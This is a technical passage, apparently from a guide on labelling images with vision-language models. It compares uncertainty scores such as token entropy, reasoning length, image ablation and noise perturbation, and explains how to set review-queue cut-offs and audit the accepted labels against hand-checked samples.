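The average entropy of the reasoning may partly measure how long the text is. Models tend to write more about questions that are hard for them, and they get more of those wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning text was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. The lengths overlapped a great deal, though, so length alone is only a rough guide to whether a particular answer is wrong.

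Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this with a small text-only model that answered 500 mathematics problems 16 times each. For every response, Mallappa averaged a measure of token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and kept the lowest average, a published method for discarding bad responses. This lowest average had an AUROC of 0.585 on one set of problems and 0.625 on the other. Preferring shorter responses did better, at 0.715 and 0.636. When Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that length explained, its AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, about the same as guessing. The average over the whole response also added nothing after the same adjustment.

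That result doesn't transfer directly to image labels. Mallappa compared different responses to the same problem, whereas a review queue compares responses to different images, some much harder than others. In Singal's tests, length did better than reasoning entropy on POPE but clearly worse on HallusionBench, so entropy was not just a stand-in for length there. Still, because counting tokens is so easy, any score averaged over the reasoning should have to beat token count on the checked sample.

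A disadvantage of length is that its scale depends on the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight text models and found that the AUROC of length dropped by 0.079 to 0.220 on benchmarks other than the one used to fit it. When Singal applied the cut-off that rejected the longest 20% of answers on POPE to HallusionBench, it accepted only 23.2% of all questions. The matching entropy cut-off accepted 45.5%, still far below the intended share. Either cut-off needs rechecking whenever the images or classes change.

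### Attention to the image

Low entropy in the reasoning can also mean that the model is following familiar wording and no longer using the image. Raghu and Pandev looked for this with attention weights. Two annotators drew boxes around every part of an image needed to answer the question. At a given token, the researchers summed the model's attention to the visual tokens inside the boxes, then averaged this sum over the attention heads of six layers. They chose the layers whose attention best matched such boxes on 100 other images.

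They took this measurement at seven points, from the first reasoning token to the last answer token. For Qwen 8B on MMMU-Pro, the boxed regions received 2.9% of all attention at the start and 0.3% at the end. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the loss was between 57% and 91%. (The main text puts the smallest loss at 53%, which is what the rounded values in its table give.)

Raghu and Pandev call this "evidence collapse", but part of it may be a side effect of writing more text. The attention weights at each token add up to 1 over everything before it, so the image's share tends to shrink as the text grows. Attention to the image as a whole fell by similar amounts, 65% to 91%. In the two Qwen models, the boxed regions received a larger share of the remaining image attention. Attention fell in nearly every response, and most of the answers were right, so a fall alone doesn't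 indicate an error.

Attention to the image during reasoning was more informative on some tasks. On HallusionBench, all three models attended to the image less when they were wrong. On MathVista, attention did not differ overall between right and wrong answers, probably because a model that has read the numbers off a figure can finish the calculation without attending to the figure again.

Raghu and Pandev tested whether attention could improve a review queue. They first accepted the answers with the lowest whole-response entropy, then rejected the 5% of these with the least attention to the image and loosened the entropy cut-off until 90% of all answers were accepted again. They ran 18 tests, each time setting up the rule on one benchmark and testing it on another. The error rate among the accepted answers fell in six tests, by up to 1.94 percentage points, and rose in 12, by up to 1.87.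 A simpler method that combined entropy and attention in one formula raised the AUROC in only four of the 18.

The rule helped mainly on MMMU-Pro and did the most harm on MathVista. Labelling presumably requires continued attention to the picture, so it may be more like the cases where the rule helped. But a gain of at most two points is small for a method that needs access to attention weights and seven extra passes per response.

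### Labelling with a reasoning model

The simplest precaution is to ask for the label first and an explanation afterwards, as Sinhal and colleagues did for tissue patches, so that the label's probability can't depend on the explanation. A prompt such as "describe the animal, then name it" makes an ordinary model reason before it answers, and a little text is enough to affect the score. On OK-VQA, Qwen3-VL-8B's prompted reasoning averaged only 49 tokens.

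When a model's reasoning can be switched off, the checked sample is worth labelling both with and without it, to compare the errors left after review as well as the accuracy. Welch and colleagues tested four models. On pet breeds, three of them had a better AUGRC with their best score without reasoning than with any score under prompted reasoning. On MathVista, three of the four did better with reasoning. Most labelling is more like recognising a breed, which takes little calculation, than like answering MathVista questions.

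The results on POPE support the same conclusion. Singal excluded the questions that the reasoning-trained Qwen did not clearly answer, then the 20% of the rest with the longest reasoning. The model was 93.8% accurate on the remaining 62.7% of the questions. The version without reasoning was 96.7% accurate on about the same share, made up of the questions with the lowest answer entropy.

If reasoning clearly improves the labels and the model has open weights, it is useful to save the mean entropy of the reasoning, its length and the answer score. Testing each separately on the checked sample shows which one works for that model. A second run without reasoning can also record the probability the model gives to the label it chose after reasoning. This adds little computation because it involves only a token or two of text, but the resulting score needs the same test.

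Commercial interfaces often hide the reasoning, so users cannot measure its entropy. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the interface does not show reasoning tokens, and log-probabilities are available only when reasoning is turned off, which is not possible with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Even where an interface returns probabilities for the visible answer, reasoning makes these the least informative probabilities in the output.

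The interface does report how many reasoning tokens each response used, and OpenAI notes that its models use fewer for simpler tasks. This count can serve as a crude uncertainty score when token probabilities are unavailable. It also depends on the requested reasoning effort and mode, so these settings have to stay the same for the whole batch. The alternative is to score each answer by the agreement among several sampled answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this score worked better with reasoning on three of the four benchmarks, but on pet breeds its PRR fell from 0.525 to 0.264 with prompted reasoning and to 0.223 with the reasoning-trained model.

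## When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose a VLM labels a photo of a crab and then one of a lobster. Both times it gives "crab" a probability of 0.98 and divides the other 0.02 in the same way. The two labels then have the same token probability, margin, entropy and any other score computed from the distribution, so no such score can separate the right label from the wrong one. Token scores can pick out an error only if the model gave noticeable probability to something else, so they can't flag a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

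A score can have a fairly high AUROC even when the model is confident in many of its wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Sixty of the wrong labels score lower than every right one, and the other 40 have the same spread of scores as the right labels. The AUROC is then 0.80 (60% × 1 + 40% × 0.5). A reviewer who starts with the lowest scores finds 60 errors in the first 60 labels, but only about four in each further 100, as many as in a random sample of the remaining labels.

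### Language habit

A VLM's answer can depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the image, as when it calls a blue orange "orange". Ta and colleagues tested several scores on VILP, a set of 900 questions, most of which suggest an answer that the picture contradicts. For Qwen2.5-VL, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.507 on VILP, close to chance, compared with 0.625 on the ordinary questions of A-OKVQA. For Gemma 3, it was 0.528 on VILP and 0.530 on A-OKVQA, so entropy was nearly useless on both.

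Older models also made a simpler error, which was to say "yes" too often. In *Verb Mirage*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven open models yes-or-no questions about human actions in pictures. For a picture of someone holding a cup, one question might be whether someone is holding a cup and another whether someone is washing one. LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 97% of the questions about actions that were in the picture, but only 41% of its "yes" answers were right. Its overall accuracy was 52%.

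| LLaVA-1.5's answer | Share of all answers | Share that were right | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 41% | High |
| No | 20% | 96% | Lower |

Reviewers who sorted the labels by token probability would tend to start with the "no" answers, nearly all of which were correct, and accept many of the wrong "yes" answers.

Yet the right "yes" answers tended to have higher probabilities than the wrong ones, and the same was true of the "no" answers. When Wang and colleagues ranked the pictures by the probability of "yes", the ranking identified the actions better than a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same dataset, with a mean average precision of 68.4 against 60.5. LLaVA evidently said "yes" too readily, but it could still tell likely actions from unlikely ones. In a labelled sample, a bias like this shows up as very different error rates for different answers. Ranking the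 pictures separately within each answer should recover some of the score's value.

A model's answers can also look reliable because it answers from habit. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026, *Consistent but Dangerous*) asked two medical models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, and included versions fine-tuned to answer consistently. They reworded each question five times and also asked it without the X-ray. The table gives the results for questions from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The last column follows from their reported accuracies, because changing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right.

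| Model | Answer varied with the wording | Same answer for every wording and without the X-ray | Accuracy with the X-ray | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 1.5% | 98.5% | 83% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | 25.4% | 44.7% | 62% | 96% |
| MedGemma-4B | 81.7% | 9.1% | 42% | 98% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | 43.6% | 53.8% | 72% | 98% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 23.8% | 60.7% | 42% | 62% |

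LLaVA-Rad would have given the same answer without an X-ray in 98.5% of cases. It would still pass most checks, because it is fairly accurate and its answers rarely contradict each other. Removing the X-ray did shift its probabilities, but not enough to change those answers.

Most of these unchanged answers were right. "Yes" is the correct answer to 81% of the PadChest questions, and the wording seems to provide further clues to the answer, since four of the five versions did much better without the X-ray than with it. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the unchanged answers "dangerous" because they may reveal nothing about the particular patient. They also found that these answers had lower average entropy than those that changed both when the question was reworded and when the X-ray was removed. An entropy-based queue would therefore tend to send labels that depend on the image for review and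 accept those that don't.

### Running the prompt without the image

The most direct test for language habit is to repeat the prompt without the image and see whether the label changes, which takes one extra run per image. A finer measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's probabilities with and without the image, shown here with invented figures. In the first two rows, the model has to name the colour of an orange, and in the third it has to name an animal.

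| Photo | Label | Probability with the image | Probability without it | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue orange | orange | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary orange | orange | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Crab | crab | 0.52 | 0.05 | 2.34 |

The crab label has the lowest probability but by far the most support from the image. The test barely distinguishes the blue orange from the ordinary one, because the model would have output "orange" even without the image. The test finds labels that don't depend on the image, and these are often right. On PadChest, reviewing the answers that stayed the same without the X-ray would have been worse than reviewing answers chosen at random. For MedGemma-4B without fine-tuning, about 97% of those answers were right, compared with about 1% of the answers that changed.

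The test is therefore more useful for groups of labels than for single ones. One can compute the share of unchanged labels in each class, then check some of the unchanged labels by hand. With five of MedGemma's layers fine-tuned, 96% of its consistent answers about degenerative changes in the spine didn't need the X-ray, compared with 80% of those about an enlarged heart and none of those about infiltrates (patches of denser lung tissue). The test may also reveal a default class. If a model names the same class whenever the image is missing, it may also choose that class for images it can't interpret, so labels of that class deserve a closer look.

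One can take the image away by omitting it, replacing it with a plain black or grey one, or swapping in a different picture. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tried the last two on 2,499 questions about whether an X-ray showed a certain finding. When a grey image replaced the X-ray, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer 85.0% of the time and the smaller MedGemma-4B 66.4% of the time. With another patient's X-ray, the larger model changed 19.6% of its answers and the smaller one changed 30.8%. The larger model was also less accurate on the dataset these questions came from (76.7% against 88.3%).

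Percentages like these need a baseline. If a fifth of all patients have a finding, two random patients have the same correct answer 68% of the time, so even a perfect model would change its answer in only 32% of swaps. Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative than either figure alone.

A related method removes only the part of the picture that the question is about. *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* compares the model's output distributions before and after the removal, assuming that it will hardly affect an unreliable answer. In the paper's tests of four models on adversarial questions, comparing only the first token worked about as well as the best existing methods that use output probabilities. Using this method for labelling would require first knowing where the object is in the image.

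In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict whether the model will answer correctly, using the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. For each of 20,000 checked answers, they record that state once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. For questions the model got right, the training penalises the network unless its confidence is higher with the real image than with the black one by a set margin. After training, the network needs only the real image, and it can give its estimate before the model writes anything.

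This score had an average AUROC of 0.786 across five models. A network of the same type trained without the black images reached 0.766, so the comparison with a black image helped only modestly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test the plain token probability of the answer, so it's unclear how much their method would improve on it. Their method also needs the model's hidden states, which commercial interfaces do not provide.

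### Ambiguous images

Some pictures fit two classes about equally well, but a model may still give the same label in every sampled answer, as with the bag it mistook for a pouch. Ta and colleagues therefore vary the image. Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, has four steps.

1. Let the model answer once with greedy decoding. This is the answer to be scored.
2. Make ten copies of the image, add slight random noise to each, and sample one answer per copy at temperature 1.
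3. Group the ten answers by meaning and pick the most typical answer in each group.
4. For every pair of different groups, multiply their shares of the answers by the distance in meaning between their typical answers. Add up the results.

The formula is

U = Σ w(j) · w(k) · d(j, k), summed over all j ≠ k,

where w is a group's share of the answers and d the distance. Suppose the ten answers are "pouch" six times, "bag" three times and "pocket" once, with distances of 0.5 between pouch and bag, 0.4 between pouch and pocket, and 0.6 between bag and pocket. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so U is 2 × (0.090 + 0.024 + 0.018), or 0.26. If all ten answers were "pouch", it would be zero.

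The table compares this method's AUROC with those of two others. VLMs Are Biased is a set of misleading pictures that can lead a model to give a memorised answer.

| Questions | Model | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 | 0.530 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
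| VILP | Gemma 3 | 0.528 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.537 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Gemma 3 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Most of the improvement over semantic entropy comes from adding noise to the images. When Ta and colleagues added noisy images to ordinary semantic entropy, its AUROC on A-OKVQA rose by 0.04 to 0.06 for the three models they tested. Their way of grouping and weighting the answers added at most another 0.022. This suits labelling, where a fixed list of classes makes grouping by meaning unnecessary. One could count how many noisy copies of an image get the same label, or average the label's probability over the copies, but either method would need testing.

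Adding noise does not reveal every confident error. On VILP the method reached only 0.65 and 0.67. Among Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers on VILP where the model's internal representation of the image was confident, the noise raised semantic entropy by 0.16 on average. If one answer in ten differs in meaning from the other nine, the entropy is 0.33 nats, so many of these answers probably didn't change.

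It's also not certain that the method measures ambiguity in the picture. Ta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.791 when they put noise only on the objects mentioned in the question and answer, and 0.752 when they put it everywhere else. The second result is still well above ordinary semantic entropy, so the method may partly be detecting answers that change easily under any disturbance.

Rewording the prompt is a poor substitute for changing the image. In a test that combined different wordings with different noisy copies of the image, all four models' answers clustered more by wording than by copy. Disagreement between answers to reworded prompts therefore mostly reflects the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

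In a labelled sample, ambiguous images appear as errors between the same two or three classes, on which people also disagree. Two people can label the sample independently to reveal this disagreement. If they often disagree about a pair of classes, allowing both labels or merging the classes may be better than looking for a better uncertainty score.

### No right answer on the list

A fixed list of classes can create false confidence. Suppose the permitted labels are "crab" and "lobster" and the photo shows a sponge. The model might give "crab" a probability of 0.020 and "lobster" 0.001, with nearly all the rest on words outside the list. Candidate scoring divides each probability by the total for the two labels, which gives "crab" a confidence of 0.95. The problem is visible in the total before dividing, here 0.021, so that total should be saved. But when the prompt tells the model to choose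 from the list, the model may put nearly all its probability on the listed labels anyway, and the total can't then be used to detect the problem.

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to uncertainty scores when the right answer is missing. They gave 12 VLMs 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight image types, including MRI, X-ray and microscopy. They compared eight scores, including the mean and maximum negative log-probability of the tokens, the negative log-probability of the chosen option's letter, and several based on repeated answers.

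With the original questions, the option letter's score was among the best for ranking on 11 of the 12 models. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the mean over all tokens. But the models were right only 34% to 47% of the time, and the AUROC of the letter's score ranged from 0.49 to 0.72.

The scores tended to work best where the model was most accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores worked best on the MRI questions, 69% of which it answered correctly. It answered only 34% of the endoscopy questions and 32% of the tissue-slide questions correctly, and no score had an AUROC much above 0.60 on either. Fazla and colleagues computed the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the eight image types for each of the 96 pairings of model and score, and it was at least 0.5 in 74 of them. Each correlation is based on only eight points, and a few were negative, including −0.50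 for Molmo-7B's option letter.

An uncertainty score is least helpful where the model makes the most errors, though some of this is unavoidable where the model is guessing. Accuracy and AUROC should therefore be measured on a labelled sample for each image type. If both are low for one type, a person should label those images.

The researchers then replaced the right option in each question with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer. The table shows the results for five of the models, using the option letter as the score. Uncertainty is on a scale from 0 to 100.

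| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in average uncertainty | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | −1.9 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 11.7% | 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | −28.3 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

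Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points across the 12 models. Average uncertainty barely changed for most of them, so a cut-off chosen on the original questions would have accepted many of the new errors. The AUROC was below 0.5 for eight of the 12. When models did choose "none", they tended to be less confident than they were in their wrong answers, so the few right labels would have come first in a review queue ordered by uncertainty.

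The scores could still predict some failures. Fazla and colleagues tested whether a model's original uncertainty predicted which of its correct answers would become wrong. When they added the "none" option but kept the right answer, uncertainty in the option letter predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. When "none" replaced the right answer, the figures were 0.65 and 0.63. The researchers see this uncertainty as a sign of which answers are fragile, but say it is not yet reliable enough to predict single cases. For a labelling project, this suggests that low-scored labels deserve suspicion even when they are right, because a small change to the prompt may alter them.

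Offering a "none of these" label is still worthwhile. Adding it when the right answer was also on the list lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 points. Without it, a model that follows its instructions has to mislabel every image that fits no class on the list. But many models will use it too rarely, and their "none" labels may get low confidence scores even when they are right, so these labels should be ranked separately from the others. The person checking the labelled sample needs the same option, or they will also have to force these images into a class.

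### Unfamiliar kinds of image

How well a model uses the option to abstain depends on how familiar the images are. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that allowing a model to abstain made it much more reliable on everyday photographs but did little for specialised images. The detailed figures come from the preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025).

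In one test, six models sorted 3,000 ImageNet photographs into ten everyday classes. Of these, 1,200 fitted none of the classes, and the prompt allowed the models to reject such images. At least 96% of the images that each model rejected did fall outside the ten classes. Llama 3.2 11B correctly rejected 72% of the 1,200, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected 99%.

The same approach worked less well on recordings of heartbeats (ECGs). The models had to sort 1,000 real recordings into normal and abnormal and reject 500 images of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, so it also rejected about 890 of the real recordings. Qwen2.5-72B rejected about 760. The much smaller Qwen2-7B made almost no mistakes of either kind, so a large model is not always the safer choice. Counting rejections on a few dozen images that clearly belong to the listed classes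 would quickly show whether a model rejects too many real images.

Wang and Nalisnick found the opposite problem when they had models sort 5,000 telescope images of galaxies into four shapes. Volunteers had already classified the images, and their disagreement measured each image's ambiguity. The models were less accurate on images that divided the volunteers more, but allowing the models to abstain helped only slightly. Agreement among several sampled answers also stayed flat as the images got harder. The researchers suspect that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to detect what makes an image ambiguous.

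One possible test of the model's confidence in a new domain needs no labelled images. The model describes the same image 20 times, and a separate program measures how much the descriptions differ. For everyday photographs, the descriptions varied more as the researchers added noise, and varied most for the images the model rejected. For galaxies, the descriptions hardly varied more for ambiguous images than for clear ones. If descriptions of clear and unclear images from a new domain vary equally little, the model's confidence in its labels probably can't be trusted there either.

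Damaged photos can cause the same kind of failure in a familiar domain, as the very dark food photos did in Ferdous's study. The models in that test had no way to decline to answer. Ferdous leaves open whether small models would decline if they could, and whether their refusals would coincide with low token probabilities.

### Errors that only checked labels reveal

The confident "crab" label for a lobster would pass all of these tests, because the model has learned the wrong boundary between the two classes. The label depends on the image, since nothing else would lead the model to answer "crab". Slight noise doesn't change the label, and a "none of these" option gets little probability because "crab" seems to fit.

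The same is true when the project and the model define a class differently. If the project classifies hermit crabs as "other", a model that labels them "crab" will do so confidently, and nothing in its output will show that the label breaks the project's rules. A score based on the tokens the model wrote also can't detect objects it left out of a list.

Comparing several models can reveal some of these errors, but models often share the same biases. Wang and colleagues combined three models' answers to yes-or-no questions that asked about an action and named an object. The combined answers were right 75.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the best single model. All three models said "yes" too often, so combining their answers couldn't remove the bias.

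That leaves checking labels by hand in each class, including those with high scores. A few checks are enough to find a large systematic error. If 20% of the confident "crab" labels are wrong, the chance that 14 randomly chosen ones are all correct is 4%. If 2% are wrong, it takes about 150 checks to be equally sure of finding at least one error.

The results also need sorting by true class, because if a model never writes "lobster", there are no lobster labels to check. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models tended to miss rare actions that were in the picture and to report common ones that were not. A random sample may contain only one or two images of a rare class, so it helps to collect more and see what the model calls them.

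## Setting a threshold and building a review queue

A review queue sends the labels with the lowest scores to people and accepts the rest. Setting one up takes six steps.

1. Decide either how many labels people can review or what error rate is tolerable. One largely determines the other, given the model and the score.
2. Check a random sample of labels by hand.
3. Choose the cut-off. If people can review 20% of the labels, it is the score that 20% of them fall below, and the sample gives an estimate of the errors that will remain. If the error rate is fixed, it is the lowest cut-off at which the sample contains few enough accepted errors.
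4. Check the cut-off on a second random sample.
5. Review every label below the cut-off and a small random share of those above it.
6. Start again from step 2 when the model, the prompt or the source of the images changes.

### What 2,000 reviews can find

Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 images, 1,500 of the labels are wrong, and people can review 2,000. Reviewing at random would find about 300 errors, a fifth of the total. To estimate how many errors reviewers would find by using a score to choose labels, assume that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean is 0 for wrong labels and d for right ones. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

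1. Find d from the AUROC. The difference between a random right score and a random wrong one has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2). An AUROC of 0.65 gives d = 0.545, and 0.80 gives d = 1.190.
2. Find the cut-off t that 2,000 labels fall below, by solving 1,500 · Φ(t) + 8,500 · Φ(t − d) = 2,000. Trial and error gives t = −0.39 for an AUROC of 0.65 and t = 0.11 for 0.80.
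3. Calculate the errors found, which are 1,500 · Φ(t). This gives about 520 and 815.
4. Divide the remaining errors by the 8,000 accepted labels. This gives 980/8,000, or 12%, and 685/8,000, or just under 9%.

The same equations give the number of reviews needed to reach a tolerated error rate of 5%.

| | Random review | AUROC 0.65 | AUROC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 2,000 reviews | 300 | 520 | 815 |
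| Errors among the accepted labels | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Reviews needed for 5% errors in the whole corrected dataset | 6,670 | 4,860 | 2,900 |
| Reviews needed for 5% errors among the accepted labels | Impossible | 9,460 | 4,530 |

The last two rows show why a project has to state whether its target error rate applies to the whole dataset or only to the accepted labels. The whole-dataset target is easier to meet because it includes the corrected labels. With an AUROC of 0.65, which is within the usual range for token scores, getting the accepted labels down to 5% errors would mean reviewing nearly everything.

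Real scores are rarely normally distributed, and the AUROC alone doesn't determine how many errors a review will find. If 60% of the wrong labels scored below every right one and the other 40% were mixed evenly among the right ones, the AUROC would still be 0.80, but 2,000 reviews would find about 970 errors. If instead 60% of the right labels scored above every wrong one and the rest were mixed evenly with the wrong ones, the same AUROC would lead to about 610. The risk-coverage curve from the checked sample is therefore a better guide than a calculation that assumes normal scores, which is mainly useful for planning before any labels have scores.

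### Choosing the cut-off from a sample

A fixed confidence threshold, chosen without checking a sample of labels, can leave too many errors or send nearly every label to review. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) tested such thresholds with a tolerated error rate of 5% in the whole dataset. Reviewing every label with a confidence below 90% left 3.2% errors on ImageNet, where an ordinary image classifier supplied the labels, but 10.1% on news headlines that GPT-4o had labelled by their stance on global warming. A 95% threshold was far too strict for GPT-4o's labels of misinformation, leaving only 0.1% errors but sending more than 97% of the labels to review.

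Their own method sets the cut-off from a random sample. For each possible cut-off, it counts the sampled labels that are both accepted and wrong, and divides by the size of the whole sample. It then adds a safety margin. A simple version of the upper limit is

p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

where p is that share and m the sample size. The method lowers the cut-off until this limit would exceed the tolerated rate. With 500 checked labels and a tolerance of 5%, the sample may contain at most 18 accepted errors, although 25 would be exactly 5%. With 2,000 checked labels it may contain 85 instead of 100, so a larger sample allows a cut-off closer to the ideal one.

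The method guarantees with 95% probability that the error rate stays within the tolerance. Trying many cut-offs on one sample doesn't weaken this guarantee, because lowering the cut-off can only add errors to the dataset. The method accepted about 60% of the labels on ImageNet and 18% on the misinformation task. On ImageNet, at most 4.7% of the final labels were wrong in 95% of 1,000 repetitions.

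The error rate among accepted labels alone can rise or fall as the cut-off moves, so controlling it requires a different procedure. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) uses Selection with Guaranteed Risk to decide which images of diatoms, a kind of microscopic algae, should go to a taxonomist. This procedure searches for the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range and tests each candidate against an upper limit on the error rate.

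A second sample is still worthwhile because neither guarantee covers trying several scores on the same labels and keeping the best. This sample can come entirely from the accepted labels. If 5% of 400 sampled labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about ±2 percentage points.

### Auditing the accepted labels

Reviewers see only low-scored labels unless someone also samples the accepted ones at random. In the example with an AUROC of 0.80, auditing 2% of the 8,000 accepted labels means checking 160, and reviewers should find about 14 errors. Finding more than about 21 would be a reason to stop and choose a new cut-off. If the error rate had doubled, they would find about 27.

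The audit can also move the cut-off automatically. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a rule that keeps the share of errors escaping review near a chosen target α. A right label leaves the cut-off where it is. For every wrong label that a reviewer finds, the cut-off changes by

η × (1 − π − α) / π

where η is a step size and π is the chance that this label would be reviewed, which is 1 below the cut-off and the spot-check rate above it.

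With a target of missing 20% of errors, a spot-check rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each error found below the cut-off lowers the cut-off by 0.002, and each error found by a spot check raises it by 0.15. The second step is 75 times as large because each error found by a spot check represents about 20 errors above the cut-off, 19 of which nobody reviewed. The steps cancel out when reviewers find 75 errors below the cut-off for each one found by a spot check. About 19 of every 95 errors are then missed, which matches the 20% target.

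Whatever the quality of the score, the share of errors that escape differs from the target, in expectation, by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the number of errors, where η is the step size and γ is the spot-check rate. If 1/η + 1/γ is 120, the limit with 1,500 errors is 8 percentage points. A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the cut-off jump about more. With a bad score, reviewers still have to check a lot of labels, and the guarantee depends on their always being right. Gibbs and colleagues also give a version that updates the cut-off once per batch, which suits a team of reviewers better than changing it after every label.

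### One cut-off for many classes

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a class whose labels are unreliable. Suppose a cut-off accepts 8,000 labels, of which 400, or 5%, are wrong. If 200 of the accepted labels are "sea urchin" and half of those are wrong, the error rate for all other classes combined is 3.8%. A random audit of 160 accepted labels would include about four "sea urchin" labels, too few to reveal the problem.

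A single cut-off also wastes reviews on classes where the model is right but has low confidence. Candès and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model is always wrong with high confidence on one group of images and always right with low confidence on another, so every review goes to the second group. MedGemma's tissue labels came close to this, with high confidence in "smooth muscle" and lower confidence in classes it recognised much better.

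Setting a separate cut-off for each predicted class solves the problem when the class has enough checked labels, but rare classes usually don't. The diatom data include hundreds of rare groups with fewer than ten specimens each, and even if ten checked labels of a class are all correct, its true error rate could be as high as 26%. Reviewing every label of such a class is safer and takes little time because there are so few.

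### What recalibration changes

Recalibration adjusts scores to match the actual share of correct labels. If it applies the same increasing function to every final score, the ranking doesn't change, so the review queue contains the same errors. Temperature scaling of a single final score works this way, as does Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. Fitting one temperature reduced the calibration error of token-based confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the ranking unchanged. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a model answering medical questions was so overconfident that the best temperature was about 48. Applying it compressed stated confidences of 0.5 to 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62 and left the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

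Recalibrated scores are still useful for choosing a cut-off by cost. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, it is worth reviewing every label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This rule only makes sense when the scores are real probabilities.

Recalibrating each group separately can change how labels rank by confidence, because it shifts one group's scores relative to another's. Candès and colleagues sorted news articles into five groups by the political leaning of their source and corrected GPT-4o's confidence within each. The share of labels accepted without review rose from 13.7% to 16.7% at the same tolerance.

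Changing the softmax temperature before averaging can also reorder labels. In this invented example, each label has two tokens, and each token has only one alternative.

| | Probabilities at temperature 1 | Mean | Probabilities at temperature 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.91 and 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Label B | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 |

The reviewer sees label A first at temperature 1 but label B first at temperature 2. The order can change even when each label has only one token. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 become 0.411 and 0.428 at temperature 3, though it describes such reversals as rare in classifiers. Averaging over tokens creates more opportunities for reversals. Only checked labels can show whether a new temperature improves the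 order, so the score at that temperature is one more to test.

Finding the confidently wrong labels takes a second source of information, however well calibrated the score is.

### Asking the same model again

Sampling ten answers per image turns 10,000 runs into 100,000, although caching reduces the computation each extra run needs. The gain is small when the answer is only a class name. A label with a probability of 0.98 will come up in about 98% of samples at temperature 1, so agreement is just a rough estimate of a probability the first run already provided. *Safety-Flag* supports this for text, since token probabilities ranked errors better than agreement for all six models it tested. Sampling makes more sense when probabilities are unavailable or the model reasons before answering.

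Changing the input between answers adds information that plain resampling lacks. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) blurs the image to five different degrees, has a small language model reword the question five times, and computes the entropy over the meanings of the five answers. This takes five extra runs per image, plus rewording the question and comparing the answers. Caching no longer helps because the image and prompt change each time.

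They measured how often the method correctly classified an answer as right or wrong. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions, plain resampling classified 72.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers correctly. Rewording alone raised this to 74.3%, blurring alone to 77.1%, and both together to 82.1%. The last figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because it depends heavily on the settings. Using a larger model for the rewording lowered it to 73.4%, and slightly different amounts of blur lowered it to between 74% and 76%. On the multiple-choice questions of ScienceQA, which are closer to labelling, the gain over plain resampling was at most 2.5 points for nine of the ten models tested.

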